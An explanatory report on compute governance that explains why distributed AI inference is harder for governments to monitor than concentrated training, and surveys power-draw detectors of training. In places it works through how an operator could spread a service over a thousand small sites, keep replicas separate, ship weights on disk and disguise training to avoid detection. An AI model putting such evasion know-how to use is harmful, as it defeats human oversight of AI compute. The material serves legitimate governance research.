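# Why Distributed AI Inference Is Harder to Monitor Than Concentrated Training

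## Training, inference and what a compute monitor looks for

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Large AI models need specialized chips, a lot of electricity and data centers, all of which governments can find and count more easily than software. Most compute governance proposals were developed around training very large models. Running the models afterwards uses the same kinds of chips but leaves different traces, so a method that detects training may miss it.

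A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer passes text through the model as tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers each request one token at a time. Both run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's H100. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, joined by fast links into a cluster because they all work on one shared set of weights. An inference service instead runs many replicas, which are complete copies of the trained model that can each answer requests independently.

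### What training and inference cost

Engineers count AI computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A chip's speed is a rate, FLOP per second. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the two rules of thumb that the field still uses. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and costs about twice as much, 4N. For a training set of D tokens this gives:

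training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

Kaplan and colleagues worked with models that use every parameter to process every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active ones. One example is V4-Pro, the larger model in a family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The main training run therefore took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes about 98 billion FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, about a hundred-billionth of the training run.

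Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so a model of any size will have used more compute for inference than for training once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For V4-Pro, that is 99 trillion tokens. If 100 million users each received ten 1,000-token answers a day, the model would reach that total in a little over three months, not counting prompt tokens.

The rules become less accurate as texts get longer. They leave out most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier in the text, and that computation per token grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, attention takes as much computation as everything else once the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token internally). For a model with a width of 8,000, that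 happens at 96,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used texts of 1,024 tokens, so they could ignore this computation. At a million tokens, the design of the attention step affects the amount of computation more than the number of parameters does. V4-Pro has more active parameters than DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 but needs only 27% as many FLOP per token at that length.

Many services also let a model try a problem several times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts the compute for k attempts at 2Nk FLOP per token, where N is the model's parameter count, so many tries from a small model can use the same total as a few from a large one. Even a monitor who learned an inference service's total FLOP therefore could not tell which model was running or how many questions it had answered.

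Inference accounts for a large share of what AI companies spend on computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computation for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. Final training runs are a small part even of research and development. Epoch AI estimated that they made up about 12% of the total at the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding one family of video models, and a similar share at OpenAI. The single long run that governments learned to look for is therefore a modest part of what the chips do. Chip counts also understate how fast inference is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

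### How computation became a target

The idea of controlling AI through hardware predates today's chatbots. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) predicted that training and inference would increasingly happen in different places. Specialized inference chips were becoming fast and energy-efficient enough for phones, cameras and cars, while training still needed so much power and computation that it would stay in a few central facilities. Hwang saw that this would make misuse harder to stop, because a company offering a model through a cloud service might notice misuse and cut off access, but could not do so when the model ran on a private device. Hwang expected regulators to respond by asking more of developers before release.

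*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection scheme that relies on training being concentrated. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the transcripts lead to the snapshots, using a procedure that keeps the model and data confidential. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. The scheme works because a big run leaves evidence on many chips. If 5% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run and their logs show it, a random sample of 90 chips has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

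Inference leaves such inspectors much less evidence. The weights don't change during inference, so a snapshot could identify the model but not show how many requests it had handled. Shavit also had other reasons for leaving inference out. Once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards, because inference needs far less communication between chips than training does. Stopping that by hardware monitoring would mean policing private computers, which Shavit considered unacceptable.

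*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest statement of the case for governing AI through computing power. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to trace. Sastry and colleagues argue that computation, by contrast, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a concentrated supply chain produces it. These properties do not all describe the same object, and the difference matters when the work is inference rather than training.

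| Property | The chips | A training run |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, when thousands share a building: 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts | Only through the building, and only while the run needs one |
| Excludable | Yes: whoever holds a chip can keep others off it | Only through the chips |
| Quantifiable | Yes: number, speed, memory, links | Yes: total FLOP |
| Concentrated supply | Yes: one company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips | No |

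Excludability and concentrated supply are properties of the hardware, so they hold whatever it is used for. Quantifiability covers both the capacity of a set of chips and the computation that went into a particular model, two measurements that Sastry and colleagues separate in a footnote. A training run has a beginning, an end and one product, so its FLOP have a natural total. Inference has no such boundary, so someone has to decide whether to add up requests by customer, model, company or month.

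Detectability is the weakest of the four. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data center does not reveal which models run there, and that most data centers also do work unrelated to AI. They add that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, which makes it extremely hard to find every place where a given model is running. This was one of their two main reasons for wanting rules on development as well as on use, so the early focus on training was partly a response to the difficulty of monitoring inference. Developers are also learning to divide one training run among distant sites, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of large, identifiable training centers "increasingly fragile".

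Sastry and colleagues expected compute monitoring to work poorly for small deployments but still identify the actors with the most inference capacity. Ownership of AI computing capacity, at least, is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

### Three ways to spread inference

"Distributed inference" can mean at least three different arrangements, and different parties hold the records in each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) makes a similar distinction for training, between runs that one company coordinates across several sites and runs in which many volunteers contribute machines and nobody is in charge. It separates the two because policy discussions kept confusing them.

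Inference can be spread across many accounts or customers, even if the machines are all in one building. A person who wants to hide a large operation could open a thousand accounts with one provider, a company that runs models for customers over the internet. That provider could still hold a nearly complete record of the operation, including accounts, payments, times and requests. If the provider rents its machines from a cloud company, the cloud company can record how many machines it rented out and for how long, but would not ordinarily keep the requests. Monitoring is harder when the operation uses several providers, because each holds only part of the record. Kryś and colleagues describe the same gap in training, where a developer could divide a run among cloud companies to stay below a legal threshold, and the companies would struggle to detect it without sharing information.

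When inference is spread across devices, it runs on phones, home computers and private servers. The user is then also the operator, the party in control of the machine, and can delete any record because it is stored on that machine. A website that distributes the weights may have a record of how often people downloaded them, and a shop may have a record of who bought the hardware, but neither record shows what anyone did with the model. Hwang foresaw this arrangement, but so far the forecast has come only half true. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues did not expect phones to run the most powerful models, and a year later Kryś and colleagues observed that running even an open-weight model on a large scale still takes specialized chips, usually in clusters and at a price most people cannot afford.

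A single operator can also spread its inference across data centers, sending each request to whichever site has room. The electricity company and landlord at each site know only about that site, but the operator could hold a record for the whole fleet, because its software has to track where it sends each request. A monitor with legal power over the operator therefore has a much easier task than one who must work from satellite pictures.

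Real services mix these arrangements. A popular chatbot has millions of clients and many data centers but a single operator, which makes it far easier to monitor than ten thousand private servers that each run the same open-weight model for a different owner.

### Four questions about the same chips

A monitor may want to know where the chips are, what kind of work they are doing, how much of it they do, and for what purpose. For concentrated training, knowing where the chips were used to give a rough idea of the kind and amount of work. A monitor who found a building with tens of thousands of accelerators on fast links could guess that its owner meant to train large models there, since few other jobs need such links. The monitor could also calculate the most computation the building could deliver by multiplying the accelerators' total speed by time.

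A cluster's location, hardware and total FLOP are not enough to tell whether it is being used for training or inference. By the rules of thumb, a cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for 112 days could train one model like V4-Pro, or it could run the finished model and process 99 trillion tokens. Only evidence about the kind of work could distinguish the two. Knowing who owns the cluster is not enough either, because cloud companies rent out much of their capacity, and Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers do not use much of the world's AI computation.

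Purpose is the hardest of the four to determine, and it was already hard for training. Shavit observed that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. In inference, even the code may be identical, so that only the requests differ.

Purpose matters because the operations that most worry governments need not be the biggest. A high-impact deployment is an inference operation whose capability, volume or use could cause large-scale harm, wherever it runs. A FLOP count reflects only the volume. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that helps someone design a new pathogen, which others could then share widely as a design. A thousand long answers from V4-Pro would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, as much as the cluster above performs in a tenth of a second.

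## Why inference can be divided among many machines

Distant machines can share a computation easily if they rarely need to exchange data. Machines training a model normally exchange data after every step, and a step may take only a few seconds. Separate copies of a model can run inference without exchanging any data with each other.

### One training step

One step processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens. In the simplest way of sharing this work, called data parallelism, every machine holds its own copy of the weights and takes part of the batch. A step then goes as follows, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online textbook:

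1. Forward pass: each machine runs its text through the model and measures the error in the predictions. It needs nothing from the other machines.
2. Backward pass: the machine works out each weight's contribution to the error. The result is the gradient, which has one number for every weight.
3. Exchange: the machines had different texts, so their gradients differ. They send these to each other and take the average.
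4. Update: every machine adjusts its weights by the same average, which leaves all the copies identical and ready for the next batch.

Without the exchange, the copies would drift apart, and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

The size of the exchange depends on the number of weights, not the amount of text. Adding machines therefore makes waiting for the network more of a problem, because each machine has less to compute per step but just as much to send. Even with the fast links inside a cluster, each of Google's TPU v5p chips must process at least 850 tokens per step to avoid waiting. Developers can make the batch bigger, but beyond some size the extra text hardly improves the gradient.

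Data parallelism is also the least demanding way to divide training among chips. A large model does not fit on one chip during training, so developers split each copy among several chips as well. Some ways of splitting it require the chips to exchange data within every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and to wait for those exchanges.

### One inference request

A replica first reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. It stores some intermediate results for each token in the KV ("key" and "value") cache so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every new token. For each token of the answer, the replica then makes another pass through the weights and reads the cache, which grows by one entry. Once the server has sent the finished text, it can delete the cache.

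Because the weights stay fixed during inference, identical replicas stay identical even when they handle different requests, so they never have to synchronize. If a user continues an earlier conversation, the user's software can send the old text with the new question, and any replica can answer.

Inference needs less memory too. *All About Transformer Inference*, a later chapter of How To Scale Your Model, compares memory use for LLaMA 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. Running the model takes 26 GB for the weights. Training it might take 140 GB for the weights and the running averages that the update step uses, plus about 2.5 terabytes of intermediate results. The main thing inference adds is the cache, which for this model takes 6.7 GB for one text of 8,192 tokens, although newer designs need far less.

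### An example with 1,000 sites

Suppose a model has 10¹¹ parameters, uses all of them for every token, and processes 10¹² tokens a day, counting prompts and answers. By the 2N rule, this takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day, or 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days. The 50-day total is about as much as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro's main training run.

If the operator divides the service equally among 1,000 sites, each site has to sustain about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so one server with eight of them is enough if it achieves 30% of its maximum speed. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 200 GB of the server's 640 GB of memory. Each site handles a billion tokens a day, which is about 4 GB of text at four bytes per token. That averages 0.4 megabits per second, which an ordinary home internet connection can carry.

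The 30% is an assumption, but published measurements come close to it. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 tokens per second for each eight-H100 server that reads prompts and 22,300 for each that writes answers. The DeepSeek model it tested has 37 billion active parameters, so these speeds are about 49% and 21% of the 16-bit maximum. DeepSeek published figures for its own service for one day in February 2025, which also appear in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. An average of 227 eight-chip servers read 608 billion tokens, 342 billion of them already cached, and wrote 168 billion. Excluding the cached tokens, this work comes to about 21% of the maximum. At that rate, each of the 1,000 sites would need 1.4 servers instead of one.

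The assumed number of sites and length of texts matter more. With 100 sites instead of 1,000, each would need ten servers and carry 40 GB of text a day. Long texts also add attention computation. Under the formula used in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), texts of about 125,000 tokens would double the number of servers each site needs, if the model has 80 layers and a width of 10,000.

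Training this model on the same 1,000 servers would require each site to send about a million times as much data as inference does. One complete gradient has 10¹¹ numbers and takes up about 200 GB at two bytes each, without compression. With a batch of 16 million tokens, the servers would finish the computation for one step in about four seconds. To keep up, each site would have to send 200 GB and receive as much every four seconds, which requires a connection of almost 400 gigabits per second. Each site would send about 4.2 million GB a day. On a 10-gigabit line, a single exchange would take 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle about 97% of the time.

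Even this understates the difficulty of training, because the model would not fit in the server's memory. The textbook counts at least ten bytes per parameter for the weights and running averages, which comes to at least 1,000 GB, and the server has only 640 GB.

An inference site must receive the 200 GB of weights when it is set up, and again whenever the operator changes the model. Each transfer moves about as much data as one step of training.

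### Serving one model from several sites

Companies already run inference in many places, mainly because of cost and chip supply. According to *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a provider usually places replicas in several regions and reserves enough chips in each for its busiest hours. This wastes chips, because people in different time zones use chatbots at different times. In a log of real conversations, the load varied by a factor of 2.9 to 33 within single regions, but by only 1.29 across five regions combined. Xia and colleagues built software that forwards requests from busy regions to quiet ones, which lowered the total cost by 25%.

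Operators of ordinary websites rarely send requests to another region, because doing so can add 200 milliseconds, while a web page may take only a few tens of milliseconds to produce. A language model often takes seconds to answer, so the user barely notices the added delay. According to *HACO* (2026), Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock both offer services that route requests among regions, either worldwide or within a chosen area, and Cloudflare runs models on chips throughout its global network. The country where a request runs can therefore change from hour to hour.

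Some engineers go further and divide a single request between two sites. Reading a prompt takes mostly arithmetic, while writing an answer takes mostly fast memory, so different chips suit the two stages. This is difficult because the first site must send the KV cache to the second. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper by researchers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that the cache for a 32,000-token prompt was about 700 MB in one of Moonshot's models, more than 5,000 times as large as the text itself. Older designs produce much more data. A group of 512 H200 chips reading such prompts would send out 3.8 terabits per second with MiniMax-M2.5, which uses conventional attention, but about 170 gigabits per second with Ring-2.5-1T, in which most layers keep only a small summary of the text. From measured speeds, the researchers calculated that 32 H200s running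 Moonshot's model would send an average of 13 gigabits per second if only the longer prompts went to the remote site.

*PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such a split with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. One data center had 344 H100s for reading prompts, another had 256 H200s for writing answers, and two 10-gigabit lines joined them. With a plain split, one request in ten waited more than 18.3 seconds for its first token. Adding a small group of chips at the first site, which began each slow answer while the cache was still being sent, reduced this to 9.8 seconds, slightly better than the 10.4 seconds with 704 H100s in one data center. The two-site system also handled at least 32% more requests for the same money, though much of that gain probably came from using H200s for the stage that suits them. The test imitated the work of AI agents, which resend mostly the same text each time, so the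 second site already had 90% of the cache on average. Uses with less repeated text would need more bandwidth.

Unlike running separate replicas, dividing requests in this way creates steady traffic between sites, so an operator who wanted to go unnoticed would do better to keep a complete replica at each site.

### What keeps inference in large sites

A replica has to fit in the memory of the machines at its site, and for the largest models one server is too small. The 1,000-site example assumes a model that uses all its parameters for every token. V4-Pro does not, because it is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its weights are in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. A replica still has to hold all of them in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. According to Wang and colleagues, V4-Pro needs at least three eight-H100 servers,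 or 24 chips. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters and the same proportions as V4-Pro would have about 3.3 trillion parameters in total and need about six servers. The operator could then divide 1,000 servers among at most 170 sites or so. (The gradient would grow as well, to about 6.5 terabytes, so training would remain far harder to spread.)

The operator can get around the memory limit by putting different layers of one replica in different places. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) deals with networks in which each server has only a few gigabytes of GPU memory. Splitting a replica this way suits volunteers with spare hardware, but the answers are slow because every token has to pass through a chain of distant servers.

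Experts are harder to separate than layers. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that the model chooses new experts at every layer for every token. If the experts are on different chips, each layer takes two exchanges, one to send the token out and one to collect the results. DeepSeek's V3 has 61 layers, so each token takes 122 exchanges. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues calculate that with one expert per chip and 400-gigabit links, communication alone limits an answer to about 67 tokens per second. In a rack that connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200, although they stress that nobody has tested this figure. Between cities, the delay matters more than the bandwidth. If each exchange took ten milliseconds, the model would need more than a second for every token.

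Chips at small sites are also harder to keep busy. To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore work on many answers at once, using each weight for all of them. How To Scale Your Model calculates that eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, running a version of LLaMA 2-13B with a smaller cache, could in theory produce about 240 tokens per second for one request and about 3,760 for 64 requests. On these chips, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading only at about 240 simultaneous requests. If the 1,000 sites had DeepSeek's mix of prompts and answers and generated text at DeepSeek's pace, each would have about 120 answers in progress.

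The problem is more serious for mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, so it needs about 30 times as many requests as a dense model to keep each expert equally busy, or several thousand at once. An operator can collect that many by spreading the experts over a large pool of chips and sending all the requests there. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) recommends this approach and concludes that hardware designers should now prioritize fast links between chips over speeding up attention.

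Operators also have more ordinary reasons to build large sites. One technician can look after hundreds of servers in one building, but not hundreds spread across as many towns, and a site with a single server stops working when that server fails. A large operator can also use idle machines for other work. DeepSeek moved servers from inference to research and training at night, when fewer people were using its models.

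All of these limits affect the cost and speed of inference more than whether it can be done. Zhao and colleagues mention that the complete V3 can run on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens per second. That is enough for one person, but it would take over 1,000 such machines to match the output of one of the SGLang Team's eight-H100 servers.

### What a monitor loses

An operator that accepts the extra cost can spread the service across many sites, so there is no single site to find. An eight-H100 server draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as eight households, based on the ratio of power to chips that Sastry and colleagues give. A satellite picture would show nothing unusual, and the electricity company would have little reason to investigate. Someone who can measure the current inside the building may still learn something from how it varies, but would first have to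 know which building to enter. Finding one site would not lead to the others, and closing it would reduce the service's capacity by a tenth of a percent.

An inference service has no clear beginning or end. It can start with three servers, grow to 1,000 over a year, and drop some of them every night.

Local records of inference also don't show the service's total computation. In a synchronized training run, all the machines are on the same step, so an inspector who learned the step number, the batch size and the number of parameters from one machine could estimate the computation of the entire run. An inference server records only its own tokens. After 50 days, each of the 1,000 sites would have performed 10²² FLOP, but an inspector could not tell from one site's logs whether the whole service had performed 10²⁵ FLOP or ten times that. Only the operator's routing records could supply the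 total.

Finally, the sites don't exchange data with each other that could reveal the operation. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies might detect a secretly divided training run from the amount of data a group of machines sends and the internet addresses it contacts. In the inference example, each site exchanges data only with users, at a few gigabytes a day, which is similar to a few hours of streamed video. The only transfer that stands out is the delivery of the weights, and an operator could send those on a disk.

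### Training can spread too

The contrast so far assumes that machines exchange data after every training step, but developers have been finding ways to exchange less. *CrossPipe* (2025), a paper on training across data centers, gives three reasons to use more than one site: local power supplies limit the size of a single site, a large site is vulnerable to outages, and cloud customers often cannot get enough chips in one region. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in several data centers, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. Large companies can also lease unused optical fiber, which lets them keep exchanging data often over longer distances.

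Low-communication methods reduce the need for such lines. In DiLoCo, the best known, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, and a second procedure turns the combined changes into one update for the shared model. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a site that computes for four seconds per step and needs 60 seconds for an exchange over the internet. Its chips are in use 6.25% of the time if it exchanges after every step, and more than 97% of the time if it exchanges every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

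Applied to the 1,000 sites, the same change gives these figures:

| Each site | Inference | Training, exchange every step | Training, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for one copy | 200 GB, plus caches | At least 1,000 GB | At least 1,000 GB |
| Data sent per day | 4 GB (both directions) | 4.2 million GB | 8,300 GB |
| Average rate | 0.4 megabits per second | 390 gigabits per second | 0.8 gigabits per second |
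| If another site fails | No effect | The step stalls until the operator removes the failed site | Work continues, perhaps with one result missing |

The gap in traffic shrinks from a factor of a million to about 2,000. A good commercial internet connection could carry 0.8 gigabits per second. Compression would reduce the traffic further, and some newer methods send less data rather than sending it less often. The traffic would also be harder to recognize. Contributors on several continents trained the model INTELLECT-1 together, using machines that exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues note that an operator could stretch out each exchange to hide the pattern.

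It is less certain that the results would be as good. By mid-2025, startups had used these methods over ordinary internet connections to train models with about 10 billion parameters, a tenth of the size in the example, and the models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues do not conclude from this that models trained this way will always do worse. The startups mainly wanted to show that such training was possible, and one follow-up study of DiLoCo found that it works better as models grow. Rahman (2026) later modeled distributed training in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that developers could train frontier-scale models on scattered hardware, but at a higher cost than in one large cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if the trend continues, large training runs could stop being physically detectable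 within a decade.

One stage of training is already mostly inference. To teach a model to reason, developers have it write many attempts at a problem, score them, and adjust the weights to favor the better ones. According to Kryś and colleagues, this can take 1,000 or more forward passes for each backward pass. At that ratio, generating the attempts would account for more than 99% of the computation by the rules of thumb. The machines that generate them need only enough memory for a replica of the model, and they send back text and scores instead of gradients. From outside, they would look much like the 1,000 inference sites, except that they send all their output to one place and repeatedly receive new weights.

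Training and inference therefore differ by degree in the amount of traffic and the number of possible sites, and the difference is shrinking. But training still has to combine what all the machines have learned into one set of weights, even if only every half hour. This requires some coordination among the sites and produces a finished model that somebody has to store. Separate inference replicas can run for years without coordinating or producing a new model.

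## Experiments that separate training from inference by power draw

Synchronized training makes a building's power draw rise and fall with every training step, because thousands of accelerators compute together and then exchange gradients together. Inference replicas do not wait for one another, so most of their fluctuations cancel out. Power draw is a side channel, a physical trace of computation that someone can measure from outside the chip. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether power draw and similar signals can reveal training to a verifier, an outside party that checks what an operator's machines did.

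### The rhythm of training

Accelerators draw the most power during the forward and backward passes. While they exchange gradients, they have little arithmetic to do and their power drops. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, each cycle takes about a second, and computing fills 55% to 80% of it. Power falls by about 30% during the exchange, but according to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of a step.

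All the chips slow down together, so their drops in power draw add up. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 667 watts per H100, which comes to almost 67 megawatts for 100,000 of them. It also cites measured swings with cycles ranging from one second, which is common, to tens of seconds.

Electricity companies can already detect this rhythm from outside the building. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, studied the current that Dominion Energy, a power company in Virginia, supplied to a 100-megawatt AI training site. The main rhythm had components at 0.4 and 0.8 cycles a second, which disappeared together on one day in July. The pattern changed every few days, which the paper attributes to changes in the cluster's jobs and settings. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center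 Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, the 0.4-cycle rhythm in Dominion's records at first looked like a grid stability problem. The engineers also knew that this customer trained AI models. Their recordings show that the rhythm reaches the grid, but not that an outsider could have worked out its cause.

### Why inference has no common rhythm

A single inference server's power draw also varies. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) measured servers with A100 and H100 chips and found that power closely followed the number of requests in progress. A chip draws 80% to 90% of its rated power while reading a prompt and 40% to 60% while generating tokens.

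Token generation repeats with every pass through the weights, but requests join and leave between passes, so the amount of work keeps changing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore expect the power fluctuations to spread over many frequencies, with no dominant one.

Adding more replicas blurs the pattern further. Suppose a replica draws an average power P and typically strays from it by an amount s (the standard deviation). At any moment, some replicas are above their average and others are below it, so their deviations partly cancel. For independent replicas, the squares of the deviations add up, not the deviations themselves. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, give the resulting rule for data centers. With N machines:

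average total power = N × P

fluctuation, independent machines = √N × s

fluctuation, synchronized machines = N × s

A fleet of 10,000 independent replicas draws 10,000 times as much power as one replica, but its draw fluctuates only 100 times as much. If each replica draws 5 kilowatts on average and fluctuates by 2 kilowatts, the fleet draws 50 megawatts and fluctuates by 0.2 megawatts, or 0.4%. If the replicas fluctuated in sync, the total would fluctuate by 20 megawatts, or 40%.

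Real replicas are not fully independent, because many users are awake at the same hours. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a site with 240 servers, using a log of requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The typical deviation fell from 58% of average power for one server to 13% for the site. The square-root rule alone would have brought it to about 4%. Most of the difference probably comes from the daily rise and fall in demand, which dominated the site's power curve. That swing takes hours, so it does not resemble one that repeats every second. Sudden bursts of demand that reach many servers at once would also weaken the smoothing.

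A large inference site therefore draws a lot of power, and its draw changes slowly. The same is true of an ordinary cloud data center, which *EasyRider* says runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs whose total power changes over minutes or hours. A training rhythm is evidence of training, but a site without one could be running inference, web hosting or many other kinds of work.

The rhythm can also link sites that are working on the same training job. If a job runs on several campuses and exchanges gradients after every step, Chaudhary and colleagues expect power draw at all of them to rise and fall together. They designed a score that compares readings from different substations. For three sites, it ranges from one third when the loads are independent to 1 when they move in unison. They tested it on a grid simulator and intended it for grid operators, but a verifier could use the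 same idea. Inference replicas have no common rhythm to compare. Training sites that exchange data only every 500 steps would probably be hard to link too, because their steps are not synchronized between exchanges.

### Recognizing training on one machine

A chip that works alone has no gradients to exchange, so its power draw varies little over each training cycle. On one A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Experiments on single machines therefore have to rely on other signs to tell training from inference.

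Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They ran 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in inference and in three kinds of training. They also ran 25 non-AI workloads, from sorting numbers to leaving the chip idle. They made ten five-second recordings of each model in each mode and of each non-AI workload, for a total of 930. A classifier (a program that learns categories from labeled examples) sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models whose recordings it had not learned from. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

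Training stood out mainly through a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this step to involve a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic. The classifier still reached about 95% with slower equipment that took only 38,000 readings a second.

In this experiment, however, the models only processed prompts during inference. They did not generate tokens, which is a large part of what an inference service does. Generating tokens depends mostly on memory, as updating the weights does, so the power draw of a server that switches between processing prompts and generating tokens might resemble training more than these recordings did.

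In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings every second from nine counters that NVIDIA's chips already report: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop model to the B200, with at most eight chips working together.

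A simple rule based on the kind of arithmetic would not have been enough to separate training from inference. In a separate test of 286 ways to run a model without training it, 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training, and reading prompts matched training almost exactly. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier therefore also used changes in the signals over time, such as whether they repeated. It was more than 99% accurate on each kind of chip when trained only on the other eight.

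In the paper's headline result, the classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows as training or not training. The abstract gives this figure for the whole collection of runs, while the results section presents it as a baseline without disguised training. The run counts support the abstract, because the figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs and so must include most of the 421 attempts to disguise training. Gargiulo and Kulp describe 98.2% as the average for disguises that the classifier had not seen before, but Rahman and Tajdari report 95.2% for that harder test, or 92.2% including operators who had studied the classifier.

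For a fleet that mostly runs inference, the false-alarm rate matters more. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at this rate a chip that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day. If 1% of a fleet's windows contained training, about three-quarters of all alarms would be false. A verifier could demand stronger evidence or wait for repeated alarms, but would then miss more short training jobs.

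### Following a drifting rhythm

A single meter for a whole building could cover thousands of chips. Companies keep recordings from such meters private, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated five-minute recordings of a data center's power draw, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and one of their own for inference. One main job, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of the AI computing load at its peak, and several small training jobs made up the rest.

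The rhythm of a real training run drifts. Each step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues first tried a test that looks for a strong signal at one fixed frequency. It detected 98% of the training recordings when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second.

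Their own detector follows the rhythm as it moves, with a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It works like this:

1. The detector cuts the recording into 16-second pieces, each overlapping the next by half.
2. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It compares each one with the middle value for that piece, so a general rise in power makes no difference.
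3. It searches for the best route through the pieces, choosing one frequency in each. A route gains points for strong fluctuations and loses points whenever it moves to a different frequency. The bigger the move, the more points it loses.
4. If the best route's average score is above a threshold, the detector reports training.

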